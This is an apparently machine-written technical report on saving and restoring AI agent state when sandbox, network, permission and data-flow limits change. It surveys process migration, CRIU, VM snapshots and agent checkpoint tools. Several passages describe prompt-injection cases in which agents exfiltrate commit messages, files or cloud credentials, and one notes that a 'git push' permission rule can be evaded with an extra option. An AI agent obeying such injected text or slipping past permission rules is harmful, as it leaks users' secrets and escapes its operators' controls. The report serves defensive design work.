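# Preserving an AI agent's state when its containment changes

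## What is an agent's state, and what is containment?

An AI agent is a language model running inside a program that can act on what the model writes by running a command, editing a file or calling an online service. During a task, the agent builds up state, which is everything that shapes what it does next, from the conversation so far to the programs it has left running. The agent also works under limits, which often change before the task is done. For example, an offline job may turn out to need a download, an owner may withdraw a password, or the agent may have to move because its machine needs an upgrade.

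Whoever runs the agent could discard it and start a new one under the new limits. This loses little work on a short task, but more as tasks lengthen. Bhardwaj (2026), in *From fork() to Fleet*, a talk on the infrastructure behind OpenAI's agents, mentioned a run of the coding agent Codex that lasted roughly three days. Saving the agent's state and carrying it across the change is a way to avoid losing that work. The problem has roots in process migration, the older practice of moving a running program between machines. However, the saved state may include access or information that the new limits should rule out.

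### How an agent runs

A language model by itself only produces text. The program around it, the harness, turns that text into action. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a system for saving and restoring agents, describes the loop that the harness runs. The harness sends the model a context containing instructions, earlier actions and their results. It checks the reply for a tool request, runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. Some tools act on local files and commands. Others reach remote services, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface for connecting agents to outside software. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a user tells the coding agent Claude Code to fix some failing tests. The agent might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, edit them and run the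 tests again.

Local commands can run inside a sandbox, an environment that isolates them from the rest of the machine. Using a sandbox is optional. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents one for Apple computers, reports that most users of coding agents don't use one, though its evidence is anecdotal. Without a sandbox, a command from the agent can generally do whatever the user's account can do.

Most sandboxes are containers or virtual machines, which differ in whether their programs share the host's kernel, the core of an operating system that handles every program's requests for files, memory and network. A container gives a group of programs a private view of files, processes and network, and limits their use of processor and memory, but those programs still call the host's kernel, and a flaw in it can let them out. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which the processor isolates from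 the host, so a program that takes over the guest kernel does not thereby control the host. Bhardwaj concedes that escapes remain possible through flaws in the software that runs the virtual machine. A third design, gVisor, intercepts a program's requests and answers them from a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program. According to *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic uses gVisor for code that its chat product runs on Anthropic's servers, a lighter operating-system sandbox for Claude Code on developers' machines, and a virtual machine for Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work.

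The harness can run inside or outside the sandbox. Cowork at first ran entirely inside its virtual machine. Anthropic then moved the agent loop out and left only code execution inside, because any failure while the machine was starting made the whole product unusable. After a move like that, the agent's conversation is outside the sandbox and its running programs are inside, so copying the sandbox doesn't save the whole agent.

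### The layers of state

An agent's state falls into six layers, and few systems keep them all in one place.

| Layer | What it holds | Where it usually sits |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | The text the model receives at its next step: instructions, conversation, file contents, command output | The harness, which sends it to the model |
| Long-term memory | Notes that outlast a session | Files or a database, from which the harness loads them into the context |
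| Framework records | The log of the session, progress through a workflow, pending steps | Log files or a database that the harness maintains |
| Workspace files | Code, documents, installed packages | The disk of the sandbox or of the user's machine |
| Process memory | Running servers, open shells, unsaved data | The working memory of the machine that runs the commands |
| Credentials and grants | Passwords and access tokens; recorded permissions | A keychain or vault, settings files, environment variables |

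When the fixed-size context window fills up, Claude Code summarizes the conversation, and detailed early instructions may be lost. A full record of the session therefore has to be stored elsewhere. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, on the company's hosted agent service, describes an append-only log kept outside both the context window and the sandbox, so that the harness can fetch earlier events. The servers that run the model also hold a cache of intermediate calculations on the context. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) puts this cache at up to 11 gigabytes for a single coding session with a large model. The servers can discard the cache and recompute it, so losing it only causes a delay, but they can't recover file changes or installed packages this way.

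How long each layer lasts depends on the system that runs the agent. In *Quine* (2026), a design that runs each agent as an ordinary Unix process, process memory is lost when the process ends. Each child process gets its own copy of its parent's environment variables, which are named settings. Files outlast both. Snapshots in Bhardwaj's design likewise restore the disk but not live process memory, so an agent that resumes from one still has the code it edited, but the test server it started is no longer running.

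A grant is a recorded permission to perform certain operations on certain resources. Grants are part of an agent's state, but they are easy to overlook because a user creates them with a click. If a user approves a shell command in Claude Code and chooses not to be asked again, the harness writes a rule into a settings file. According to Anthropic's documentation, the rule then applies to future sessions anywhere in that code repository. Approval for a file edit, given through a similar-looking prompt, lapses when the session ends.

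The layers also overlap. Claude Code writes whatever passes through a tool into a plaintext transcript. Anthropic warns in its guide to the files Claude Code keeps that if the agent opens a .env file, where developers commonly keep passwords, the password ends up in the transcript. According to the same guide, a heap snapshot, which is a dump of the program's memory for debugging, contains the full conversation and any credentials the process held. Saving the conversation can therefore also save credentials that were meant to be left behind.

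*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a security study of agents that return to earlier saved states, models an agent as a set of components that each evolve separately, and distinguishes them from an outside world of mailboxes, payment systems, databases and remote services. Returning the agent to a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of some or all of its state, leaves the outside world as it is. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a data-cleaning agent updates a remote database and writes a local report on what it changed. Restoring the earlier files removes the report but leaves the database updates in place. Their system can reverse some such external effects by issuing a second operation that undoes the first. Disclosure cannot be reversed this way, and *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of teaching slides from UT Austin, notes that "no rollback un-sends a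 key". Most checkpoints also restore only some of the layers inside the agent, and the line between the layers they restore and those they skip is called the recovery boundary.

### Containment as four limits

Containment is all the limits on an agent. Those limits should ensure isolation, which means the agent can affect and learn only what its containment allows. It helps to treat containment as four separate limits, because a system can get three right and fail on the fourth.

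The execution environment determines which files, processes and devices the agent's commands can access. *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for agents, makes only permitted file paths visible inside its sandbox and blocks communication with programs on the host.

The network limit determines which other machines those commands can reach. The cloud version of Codex works offline by default. The owner can allow access to a list of domains and, as OpenAI's *Agent internet access* recommends for extra security, restrict requests to the kinds that normally fetch data. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a sandbox that combines network isolation with filesystem isolation. Neither is enough alone, because an agent with unrestricted network access can send out any file it can read, and one with unrestricted disk access may find a way to reopen the network.

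Permissions determine which actions go ahead, which need a person's approval and which the system refuses. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes permissions from technical limits. The sandbox mode determines what Codex can do, and the approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask. The harness, not the model, enforces permissions. Telling Claude Code in a prompt to stay away from a folder affects what it attempts, but only a rule affects what Claude Code allows. Authority means the effects the surrounding system will permit, as distinct from the actions an agent can name or request. Permission rules can also miss cases. A Claude Code rule against commands that begin with "git push" does not catch the same operation with an extra option between "git" and "push", and Anthropic's documentation directs users who need firm enforcement to the sandbox.

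Data flow, the last of the four, concerns where information may go once the agent has it. An attack on Cowork that an outsider reported to Anthropic shows why it needs its own category. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's account through Anthropic's own API, which Cowork must reach to work. The attack did not breach the virtual machine, and the network filter allowed the upload because its destination was permitted. Anthropic fixed the problem with a proxy that accepts only requests bearing the session's own token. *Flowsh* takes a more general approach and forces each command's input and output through channels that it can monitor. Systems of this type often label data by how secret and how trustworthy it is.

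In *Sandboxing and AI*, the security engineer Kingscote (2026) instead divides containment into seven layers. Several closely match the four limits, but caps on computing resources and monitoring match none of them. Both are worth having, but a cap on processor time does little to change what an agent can reach or learn, and monitoring detects a breach without setting a limit. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) raises a more awkward problem for any such list: sandboxing works only if every relevant effect passes through it. Its example is the agent system IronClaw, which runs tools in a tightly controlled environment when it calls them directly, but not when the call goes through an MCP server.

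### Prompt injection and least privilege

This machinery would matter less if agents reliably followed their owners' instructions. The main reason they don't is prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants text that steers the model away from the user's task. In the indirect form, the text sits in a web page, file or email that the agent reads while working. The model takes in instructions and data as one stream. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), likens the result to an "inherently confusable deputy", a servant with real powers whom an outsider can talk into misusing them. In an example from OpenAI's documentation, a user tells Codex to fix an issue on GitHub, a site where developers share code and report bugs. The issue looks like an ordinary bug report but includes a command to run, which sends the latest commit message,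 the note attached to the last change in the code, to a stranger's server.

Training reduces the problem considerably. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that single attempts on one benchmark succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1 per cent of the time, rising to 5 or 6 per cent after a hundred attempts that adapted to the model's responses. The figures look worse when the user supplies the malicious text. In an internal exercise, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into pasting a prompt that asked for cloud credentials among other setup steps, and Claude sent the credentials out in 24 of 25 repetitions.

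The standard response is least privilege, which gives each component only the access its task requires, so that a successful attack gains little access. Bhardwaj describes virtual machines in which the software behind the disk can reach storage but not the network, and the reverse holds for the software behind the network connection. The developer of an ordinary program can often work out the necessary access in advance. The access an agent needs tends to become clear as it works, so applying least privilege properly means changing the agent's limits during the run.

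### When the limits change

A containment change can tighten an agent's limits, loosen them, or replace them with others of roughly equal strength. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes three tiers of containment, from tightest to loosest. The first only allows an agent to read, the second allows it to edit and test inside an isolated workspace, and the third adds network access, credentials and deployment.

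Tightening containment is simple when it happens before the agent starts, because the agent has read nothing yet. Codex's cloud version has network access and secrets during a setup phase, then removes the secrets and, by default, cuts the network before the agent starts. *Sandlock* (2026), a sandbox for Linux, lets the surrounding program revoke network access when setup ends and untrusted code begins to run. Changes partway through the agent's work are harder, and they are routine. A user can open Claude Code's permissions menu while the agent is busy, and a new rule takes effect from the next tool call, but everything the agent has already read stays in its context.

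A sideways move, such as from a container to a virtual machine or from one server to another during an upgrade, replaces the environment but is meant to keep the same limits. Even if the policy's wording stays the same, its effect may change. For example, a local network address that led to a harmless test database on the old server may lead to something else on the new one.

### A running example

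Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The agent works in an offline sandbox. It reads the bug report, including comments from strangers, and a private configuration file that shows how the program connects to its database. Over several hours it edits the code, keeps notes and leaves a test server running. It then finds that the fix depends on a newer version of a library, so it needs access to a package registry, a public server where developers download code. To test the result, it also needs a credential to deploy to staging, a test copy of the live service. The developer grants both. Later, while the agent is still working, the developer revokes the credential.

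The UT Austin slides use the programmer Simon Willison's phrase "lethal trifecta" for the three things a data leak requires: private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. While offline, the agent has the first two. Access to the registry may supply the third. Gaining that access doesn't change the agent's state, but a hidden instruction in a stranger's comment, harmless for hours, could now cause the agent to send out the database password. The credential stops working when it is later revoked, but a copy may remain in the transcript, a rule that approves the deploy command may remain in a settings file, and whatever the agent has already deployed stays on staging.

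The developer could handle the first change by starting a fresh agent with only registry access, but would lose the diagnosis, the edits, the notes and the test server. Or the developer could carry everything over, including the stranger's comment and the database password, into an environment that can send data out. Anthropic ran into both kinds of failure with the first version of its hosted agents, which kept the log, harness and sandbox in a single container. When a container failed, the session and the agent's work were lost. And because code written by the model ran in the same container as the credentials, an attacker could get them with a prompt injection that only had to make Claude read its own environment. With those tokens, the attacker could start new sessions free of the original restrictions, without having to break out of the container.

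## What do process migration and checkpointing already solve?

The developer in the running example wants to keep the agent's edits, its notes and the test server it left running. The edits and notes are files, so they are easy to copy. The test server is harder to copy because part of its state is in the kernel's tables. Operating-system researchers have worked on moving such programs since at least the early 1980s, and their methods can now move a whole virtual machine with a pause of a fraction of a second. Most of this work is meant to make the move invisible to the program and leave its access unchanged, whereas a containment change deliberately alters that access.

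### Moving a process between machines

A process is a running program together with its memory and the kernel's records about it. *A Survey of Process Migration Mechanisms* (Smith, 1988) defines process migration as transferring enough of a process's state for it to run on another machine. The amount of state needed depends largely on how many connections the process has to things outside its own memory.

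*Process Migration in DEMOS/MP* (Powell and Miller, 1983) describes moving processes between networked processors in an experimental operating system. In this unusually tidy system, a process reaches everything outside its memory by sending messages over links. A link is a protected address that the kernel manages and that one process can pass to another. The process's table of links therefore covers all its connections to files, other processes and the system itself.

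To move a process, the source kernel stops it and queues any messages that arrive for it. It then sends the destination kernel a request to take the process. The destination kernel creates an empty process record under the same identifier and copies in the process's state, followed by its program and data. The source kernel forwards the queued messages, deletes its own copy and leaves an eight-byte forwarding address. The destination kernel then restarts the process. Other processes may still hold links to the old location, so the old machine forwards their messages and sends each sender's kernel the new address. In the worst case that Powell and Miller observed, two messages had to be forwarded before the new address arrived.

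The moved process's own links keep working throughout, because a link means the same thing on every machine. Powell and Miller liken links to capabilities, references that both identify a resource and permit its use, so moving the process also moves its authority. The destination kernel can refuse the whole process, an option they discuss for machines under different administrators, but they describe no way to accept a process with fewer links than it had.

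The forwarding address is a small example of a residual dependency, which is anything a moved process still needs from its old host. *Transparent Process Migration* (Douglis and Ousterhout, 1991) describes larger ones in Sprite, an operating system that ran jobs on idle workstations and sent them back when a workstation's owner returned. Sprite's process migration had been in regular use for over two years, and about 30 per cent of user activity ran on machines other than its home machine. Douglis and Ousterhout write that, for each piece of a process's state, the system must transfer it, leave it in place and forward operations to it, or ignore it and use whatever the new machine has instead.

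When Sprite moved a process to another machine, it transferred the process's memory and open files. It forwarded requests for the time of day to the home machine, because the machines' clocks disagreed and time might otherwise have appeared to run backwards. Sprite did not move processes that wrote directly to a display's memory, because the display could not move with them.

Moving open files was harder than Douglis and Ousterhout expected. Their first version closed each file on the old machine and reopened it on the new one. But Unix programs often delete a file while still using it, and the system keeps such a file only until the last program closes it, so some files disappeared before they could be reopened. Their second version opened the file on the new machine first, but the file server then treated the file as shared between two machines and stopped caching it. They finally wrote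 server code to hand over each file in a single step.

Forwarding slows the process down and ties it to its old machine, which has to stay switched on. *Live Migration of Virtual Machines* (Clark, Fraser and colleagues, 2005) reports that process migration saw very little practical use after the research of the 1980s, and cites a 2000 survey by Milojičić and colleagues that lists such residual dependencies as a possible reason. For an agent, these dependencies are also a security problem. If an operator moves an agent to cut it off from its old machine, but the system still forwards its file requests there, the move has failed even though the agent runs correctly.

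### Checkpointing a process with CRIU

CRIU, short for Checkpoint/Restore in Userspace, is a Linux tool that saves running programs to files and recreates them later, on the same machine or another. It could save the developer's test server. CRIU's *Checkpoint/Restore* describes the procedure.

CRIU first freezes the process and all its descendants. It finds them through /proc, a directory where Linux exposes information about running programs, and stops each one through the interface that debuggers use. It then records each process's memory layout, open files and processor registers. Some information is available only from inside a process, so CRIU injects a small piece of "parasite" code to read the memory contents and the credentials (the user identity and privileges under which the process runs). Because the memory contents are saved, any password in memory ends up in the saved files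 too. CRIU then removes the parasite and puts the original code back.

By default, CRIU kills the original processes after saving them. An option leaves them running, but CRIU's manual calls it "pretty dangerous" because a program that keeps running can delete files or change network connections that the checkpoint relies on, which may make a later restore fail.

CRIU restores a checkpoint by turning itself into the saved program. It reads the checkpoint files to work out which processes share which resources, then recreates the process tree. Next it opens files, creates sockets (the endpoints of network connections), sets up the private views of the system that containers use, and fills in memory. CRIU then has to remove its own code to make room for the program's, but it can't safely delete code it is running. So it jumps to a tiny "restorer" in a part of memory that neither CRIU nor the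 program uses. The restorer removes CRIU's code, moves the program's memory to its original addresses, and restores the timers, credentials and threads. CRIU leaves the timers until this stage so that they don't go off early, and the credentials because it needs its own, higher privileges for the earlier work.

The restored process therefore has the privileges it had at the checkpoint. The procedure doesn't check whether it should still have them, which is reasonable because CRIU's goal, according to its developer guide, is to return processes to exactly the state they were in before. But if an administrator has reduced the program's privileges since the checkpoint, something other than CRIU has to apply the reduction again.

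CRIU also can't save every program. CRIU's *What cannot be checkpointed* explains that by default it saves a group of processes only if they have no connections to anything outside the group. CRIU's *External resources* describes how an operator can declare exceptions, though CRIU can't rebuild all of these connections itself. File locks also need a special option, because CRIU can't determine whether a process outside the group relies on the same lock. CRIU has no general method for programs that use hardware devices, since a program may have loaded state into the device and every device stores state differently. It also can't save a program with a window on an ordinary Linux desktop, because part of that program's state is in the display server. An agent that tests a web page in a browser on the user's own desktop would run into this limit.

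Network connections are a partial exception. Linux lets CRIU take apart and rebuild one end of an established connection without exchanging any packets with the other end. This works only while the other end still has the connection open, so it suits a quick move better than a checkpoint restored the next day.

### Moving a whole virtual machine

One way to avoid leaving state behind in the kernel is to move the kernel too. Clark and colleagues did this by moving entire virtual machines. The interface between a virtual machine and the software beneath it is narrow, so the move leaves few or no residual dependencies on the old host, and the operator can shut it down. The kernel's records of open connections move with the machine, so a game server can change hosts while its players stay connected.

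The simple method is to stop the machine, copy its memory and start it again on the new host. Clark and colleagues calculate that moving 512 megabytes of memory this way would stop the machine for 32 seconds over a link of 128 megabits per second, and for 8 seconds over a link four times as fast. They chose pre-copy migration instead, which an earlier system called V had used for single processes. The host copies all the machine's memory while the machine keeps running. It then copies the pages that changed during the first round, then those that changed during the second, and so on. When little remains, the host pauses the machine and sends the rest.

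Suppose a machine has 8 GB of memory, the link carries 1 GB per second, and the running programs change 0.25 GB of memory per second:

| Round | Data sent | Time | Memory changed meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 GB | 8 s | 2 GB |
| 2 | 2 GB | 2 s | 0.5 GB |
| 3 | 0.5 GB | 0.5 s | 0.125 GB |
| Final, with the machine paused | 0.125 GB | 0.125 s | None |

The migration takes 10.625 seconds instead of 8, but the pause drops from 8 seconds to 0.125. Round *n* sends *M*(*d*/*b*)<sup>*n*−1</sup>, where *M* is the size of the memory, *d* is the rate at which it changes and *b* is the speed of the link. The rounds shrink only if *d* is smaller than *b*. Clark and colleagues wrote a test program that changed memory at 320 gigabits per second, far faster than any Ethernet link of the time could copy it.

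Real programs rewrite a small set of memory pages over and over, so copying those pages early is wasted effort. Clark and colleagues call this set the writable working set, and it limits how short the pause can be. Their system stops the copying rounds when less than 256 kilobytes remain, or when keeping up with changes to memory would take more bandwidth than the administrator allows. In their tests, copying a busy web server with 800 megabytes of memory took 62 seconds for the first round and 9.8 seconds for later ones, and then the server went offline for 165 milliseconds. The pause was 60 milliseconds for a server running the game Quake 3 and 210 milliseconds for a more demanding web benchmark.

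The handover also guards against failure. The new host reserves space before copying starts, and the old host's copy remains the primary one until the new host confirms that it has received everything. If something goes wrong before then, the machine keeps running on the old host. The two copies never run at the same time, which matters even more for an agent that can send messages or spend money.

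These results depend on both hosts being on the same local network and the machine's disk being on shared storage that either host could reach. The machine kept its network address and its disk stayed where it was, so its access could hardly have changed. An agent whose workspace is on a local disk needs that disk copied as well, which Clark and colleagues left for later work.

### State on several machines, and effects outside them

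An agent's state is often spread over more than one machine, for instance when the harness runs outside the sandbox. A checkpoint should capture everything as it was at a single moment. One computer can usually simulate this, but it is hard for several computers without a perfect shared clock (Blanton, 2026, *Global States*, lecture slides).

Suppose an operator saves the sandbox, the agent then fixes a file and passes its tests, and the operator saves the harness's log afterward. On restore, the log contains a passing test result for a fix that is missing from the sandbox. The standard definition of a consistent snapshot rules this out by requiring that every message recorded as received is also recorded as sent. A snapshot may record a message as sent but not yet received, because the message was in transit and the snapshot can store it for later delivery.

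*Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) describes a way to record a consistent state of a distributed system while it keeps running. One process records its state, then sends a special message called a marker on each of its outgoing channels before it sends anything else. When another process receives its first marker, it records its state and sends out markers in the same way. It also stores the messages that arrive on each of its other incoming channels until a marker arrives there, because those messages were in transit. Each channel delivers messages in order, so anything a process sends after recording its state arrives behind its marker. The receiver has recorded its own state by then, so the snapshot cannot show a message as received but not sent.

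The method requires every participant to handle markers. An operator who controls both the agent's harness and its sandbox can arrange this, or pause the agent between steps and save the harness and sandbox together. The package registry and the staging service in the running example do not participate, so a rollback leaves the agent's deployment in place.

Researchers on crash recovery call this the output commit problem. A system can't take back an output, so it should release one only when it is certain never to have to roll back to a point before that output. The usual method is to save the system's state, or enough of a log to reconstruct it, before releasing each output. This delays every output. If the system crashes just after saving, the saved state may not show whether the output was sent, so the system has to send it again and rely on the receiver to discard duplicates.

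This works for accidents, because recovery always starts from a point after the system decided to send. It doesn't help a developer who restores an older checkpoint on purpose, because the agent's records then omit a deployment that happened.

### What a restored machine brings back

Leaked information is also an output, and Garfinkel and Rosenblum (2005), in *When Virtual is Harder than Real*, observe that rolling back a virtual machine doesn't erase what an attacker has learned from it. Their example is S/KEY, a login system that sends passwords unencrypted because each works only once. An attacker who has recorded some of those passwords can use them after a rollback, because the restored machine has no record of their use.

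According to the same paper, a rollback can also remove a security patch, reactivate a disabled account, bring a retired encryption key back into use, reopen a firewall or reinstate malware that someone had cleaned up. Checkpoints also keep secrets for longer than developers intend. Even after a program erases a key from its memory, an earlier checkpoint on disk still contains it.

Garfinkel and Rosenblum also warned about the random numbers used in encryption, which must be secret and new. If a machine generates a random number before a checkpoint and uses it afterwards, every restore from that checkpoint uses the same number. This was only a theoretical concern in 2005, but *When Good Randomness Goes Bad* (Ristenpart and Yilek, 2010) showed that it affected widely used software.

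In their first experiment, they opened a browser in a virtual machine and took a snapshot, as a checkpoint of a virtual machine is usually called. They restored the snapshot and visited one secure website, then restored it again and visited another. To set up an encrypted connection at the time, the browser usually picked a secret, encrypted it and sent it to the website, and both sides derived their keys from it. Firefox 3.5 on Windows and Firefox 3.0 on Ubuntu sent the same secret to both sites in every trial, unless the user moved the mouse far enough in between to supply fresh randomness. Whoever ran the first site could therefore decrypt a recording of the visit to the second. Chrome 4.0 on Ubuntu had the same flaw if the browser had visited a secure site before the snapshot. On Windows, Chrome, Internet Explorer and Safari never sent the same secret to different sites, though they sometimes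 repeated one to the same site.

Their attack on the Apache web server was worse, because it exposed the server's long-term private key. Apache could sign its connections with an algorithm called DSA, which needs a new secret random number *k* for every signature. For a message with hash *h*, the signature consists of a number *r*, which depends only on *k*, and a number

*s* = *k*<sup>−1</sup>(*h* + *xr*) mod *q*,

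where *x* is the private key and *q* is a public prime. If the server signs two different messages with the same *k*, both signatures have the same *r*, and anyone who sees them can calculate

*k* = (*h*<sub>1</sub> − *h*<sub>2</sub>)/(*s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>2</sub>) mod *q*, and then *x* = (*s*<sub>1</sub>*k* − *h*<sub>1</sub>)/*r* mod *q*.

An attacker who has *x* can impersonate the server. Before each connection, Apache by default added only the time in seconds, a process number and part of the program's working memory to its random number generator. These can be the same after two restores.

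All these attacks need a snapshot that includes memory. Ristenpart and Yilek thought the flaws they found would not affect disk-only snapshots, but they didn't test this. Agent systems that save only the disk, like Bhardwaj's, probably avoid this problem, but restoring an old snapshot can still bring back old keys and undo patches.

The weakness affected the operating system as well as individual applications. *Not-So-Random Numbers in Virtualized Linux and the Whirlwind RNG* (2014) reports cases in which Linux's random number generator produced exactly the same output every time a machine resumed from the same snapshot.

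### How Firecracker handles duplicates

Duplicating a machine's state has since become part of normal operation. Firecracker runs small virtual machines for AWS Lambda, Amazon's service for running code on demand. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) explains that such services tend to spend most of their start-up time loading and initializing code, so initializing one machine, taking a snapshot and starting many copies from it (forks, in this report's terms) saves time.

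AWS's *Working with snapshots* warns developers that all machines started from one image have the same memory, disk contents and open connections. It advises them to generate identifiers and secrets only after a machine starts. AWS also provides a hook, code that runs at launch, to replace any that already exist. Developers may also need to reopen connections.

The Virtual Machine Generation ID lets the kernel refresh its random number generator automatically after a virtual machine is cloned or restored to an earlier state. UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID* specifies the ID as a random 128-bit number that the host places where the virtual machine can read it. The number changes when the machine is cloned or restored, but stays the same through a pause, a reboot or a live migration, since none of these creates a duplicate. When Firecracker resumes a machine from a snapshot, it writes a new number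 and notifies the machine, and Linux uses the number as fresh randomness.

Firecracker's *Entropy for Clones* notes that the fix covers only the kernel. Some programs and libraries keep their own stores of randomness, which remain identical in every copy, so AWS supplies a modified version of OpenSSL, a common encryption library. AWS's *#snapsafety* (2024), the slides for a conference talk, calls the mechanism "slightly racy" because a program may ask for random numbers before the machine has handled the notification. FOSDEM's *#snapsafety*, the abstract of that talk, mentions that two copies may also appear on one network with the same network settings.

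Notifying a program that it has been copied departs from the older goal of an invisible move. A program can safely ignore a change of host, but it has to be told when it has become one of several copies so that it can respond. Garfinkel and Rosenblum proposed such a notification in 2005. They also suggested keeping user accounts and firewall rules in separate storage that a rollback doesn't touch. For agents, the second suggestion may matter more, because it lets a checkpoint restore the agent's work without restoring its old permissions.

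### Which assumptions hold for agents

Much of this carries over directly to agents. The programs in an agent's sandbox are ordinary processes, so CRIU and virtual machine snapshots work on them. The conversation is easier to move than a process because it is text and doesn't depend on memory addresses or kernel tables. The rule that only one copy runs at a time also applies, as does the definition of a consistent snapshot, at least for the parts the operator controls.

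Douglis and Ousterhout wanted a moved process to have the same access to files and devices as it had at home, but that goal does not carry over to an agent whose containment changes. Suppose the developer in the running example restores a checkpoint made before the staging credential was revoked. A perfect restore brings back the credential in the test server's memory and the rule that approves the deploy command. The staging service will reject the credential if the developer revoked it there, but not if the developer only deleted the agent's copy. A system for agents therefore has to be able to remove state on purpose, as well as transfer, forward or ignore it. Tools like CRIU do little to help with removal, because they copy memory without identifying which bytes are a password.

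The older systems were also designed for hosts that could rely on one another. The DEMOS/MP kernels trusted each other, and Clark and colleagues worked within a single cluster. Garfinkel and Rosenblum point out that a virtual machine is only as trustworthy as the least trustworthy host it has run on, since any of them could have tampered with it. Likewise, an agent that moves from a developer's laptop to a company's servers could have been tampered with on the laptop.

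Another difference is that an ordinary program usually detects that it lacks access when a request fails, while an agent also acts on what it reads about its limits in its context. If the conversation records that the network is off, the agent may keep working around a missing library after the developer has opened the package registry. If it records a successful deployment, the agent may keep trying to deploy after the developer has withdrawn permission. Restoring the conversation exactly also restores this outdated information, so the harness has to add a correction.

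Sprite hid migration from processes, with a few exceptions. When a process queried the amount of available physical memory, it got the figure for its current host, because the figure for its home machine would have been useless. Similarly, after a containment change, information about what an agent may do needs to come from the new environment, not from the checkpoint.

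## What do today's agent checkpoints save?

Most agent products save far less than CRIU or a virtual machine snapshot does. *Safe to Resume?*, by Wu and colleagues, examines twelve systems that can return an agent to an earlier point and sorts them by recovery boundary. Some restore the framework's records, some restore the files in the agent's workspace, and some restore the whole environment, including running programs. The boundary determines how much work survives a containment change and what else comes back with it, which may include things the new limits should not allow.

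### Three recovery boundaries

LangGraph is a framework in which developers lay out an agent's work as a graph, where each node is an operation such as a call to the model or to a tool. It runs the graph in rounds and, if the developer has turned on persistence, saves the messages, the intermediate results and the operations due next at the end of each round. The developer can resume from the latest checkpoint or an older one, and LangGraph then runs every later operation again. Resuming doesn't change the workspace, so if the agent in the running example went back to a point before it edited the code, its files would still contain the edit but its conversation would not mention it.

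Cline, a coding agent that runs inside a code editor, saves a copy of the workspace after it edits a file or runs a terminal command. It stores the copies in a "shadow" repository of Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code. This repository is separate from the project's own and includes files the project doesn't track, which may include a .env file of passwords. Cline links each copy to a point in the task's history, and the user can restore the files, the history or both. Cline doesn't save running programs, software installed elsewhere on the machine or files outside the workspace.

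Systems that save the workspace differ in the details. Hermes, a general-purpose agent, saves the workspace just before it writes a file or runs a command on its list of destructive ones. It skips files larger than 10 megabytes. A rollback removes only the most recent turn of the conversation.

E2B provides cloud sandboxes and saves a sandbox when the application requests it. It briefly pauses the sandbox, copies its disk and memory, and then resumes it. Restoring creates a new sandbox from the copy, and an application can create many sandboxes from the same copy.

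| System | What a checkpoint saves | When it saves | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Messages, intermediate results, pending operations | After each round, if persistence is on | Workspace files, running programs |
| Cline | All workspace files, linked to a point in the task history | After file edits and terminal commands | Running programs, system software, files outside the workspace |
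| E2B | The sandbox's disk and memory, including running programs | When the application requests it | Anything outside the sandbox, including the harness if it runs elsewhere |

None of the three undoes external effects. By default, they also set no time limit on checkpoints or on any passwords saved in them.

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing AI systems, falls between Cline and E2B in how much it saves. According to UK AISI's *Agent Checkpointing*, it saves the agent's messages, a log of events and chosen directories in the sandbox. By default, it saves every 500,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), after waiting for the current turn to end. A turn is one model reply and the actions that follow from it. To resume, Inspect copies the directories into a new sandbox, so any running programs are lost. The copying runs with full administrator rights,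 so Inspect first checks the saved files and refuses, for example, any program marked to run with its owner's privileges.

Inspect also restores the agent's running totals of tokens, time and cost, so a crash doesn't give the agent a new budget. But it doesn't restore the totals for limits that cover only part of a run, so a checkpoint can lose the usage counted toward a limit as well as the agent's work.

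### How DeltaBox saves and restores in milliseconds

Copying a whole sandbox takes around a second, which is tolerable once an hour. But some agents search for a solution by trying one fix, testing it, returning to an earlier state and trying another, so they need a checkpoint at nearly every step. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that one step of a search for a code repair changed, on average, 12.2 per cent of the process memory and about 0.005 per cent of the files. The DeltaBox system therefore saves only the changes.

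It stores files in layers. The agent can write only to the top layer, and when it changes a file from a lower layer, the changed version goes into the top one. A checkpoint freezes the top layer and puts an empty layer above it. A rollback switches to the stack of layers recorded at the checkpoint and puts an empty layer on top. Neither operation copies the files.

Linux has a layered filesystem, overlayfs, that fixes its stack of layers when it starts. Changing the stack requires closing every open file, and in these tests that meant restarting the agent's process, which took 0.4 to 17 seconds. Dong and colleagues modified overlayfs to switch layers under a running program in 0.19 milliseconds. The program may still have files open from before the switch, and Sprite also had this kind of problem. When the program next uses such a file, the modified filesystem looks it up again in the current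 layers.

DeltaBox saves memory with the Unix fork operation, which duplicates a process almost instantly because the two processes share memory until one of them writes to it. At each checkpoint, DeltaBox forks the agent's process and keeps the frozen duplicate as a template. In the background, CRIU writes to disk whatever memory has changed since the last checkpoint. To restore, DeltaBox kills the current process, switches the layers and forks the template. If DeltaBox has discarded the template to free memory, CRIU rebuilds the process from disk, loading each piece of memory when the program needs it, and the restore takes 9.29 milliseconds.

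The fast method works only if the agent has a single thread and no other programs running at the checkpoint, because forking duplicates only one thread of a process. Otherwise DeltaBox uses CRIU, as it would have to for the test server in the running example. DeltaBox also keeps connections to the model in a separate proxy process, because a duplicate with half of a live connection would fail.

Dong and colleagues compared methods by replaying recorded searches on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from software projects. The searches averaged about 26 checkpoints and 28 restores each.

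| Method | Average checkpoint | Average restore |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |
| CRIU, with files copied separately | 568 ms | 610 ms |
| Firecracker virtual machine snapshots | 648 ms | 2,568 ms |
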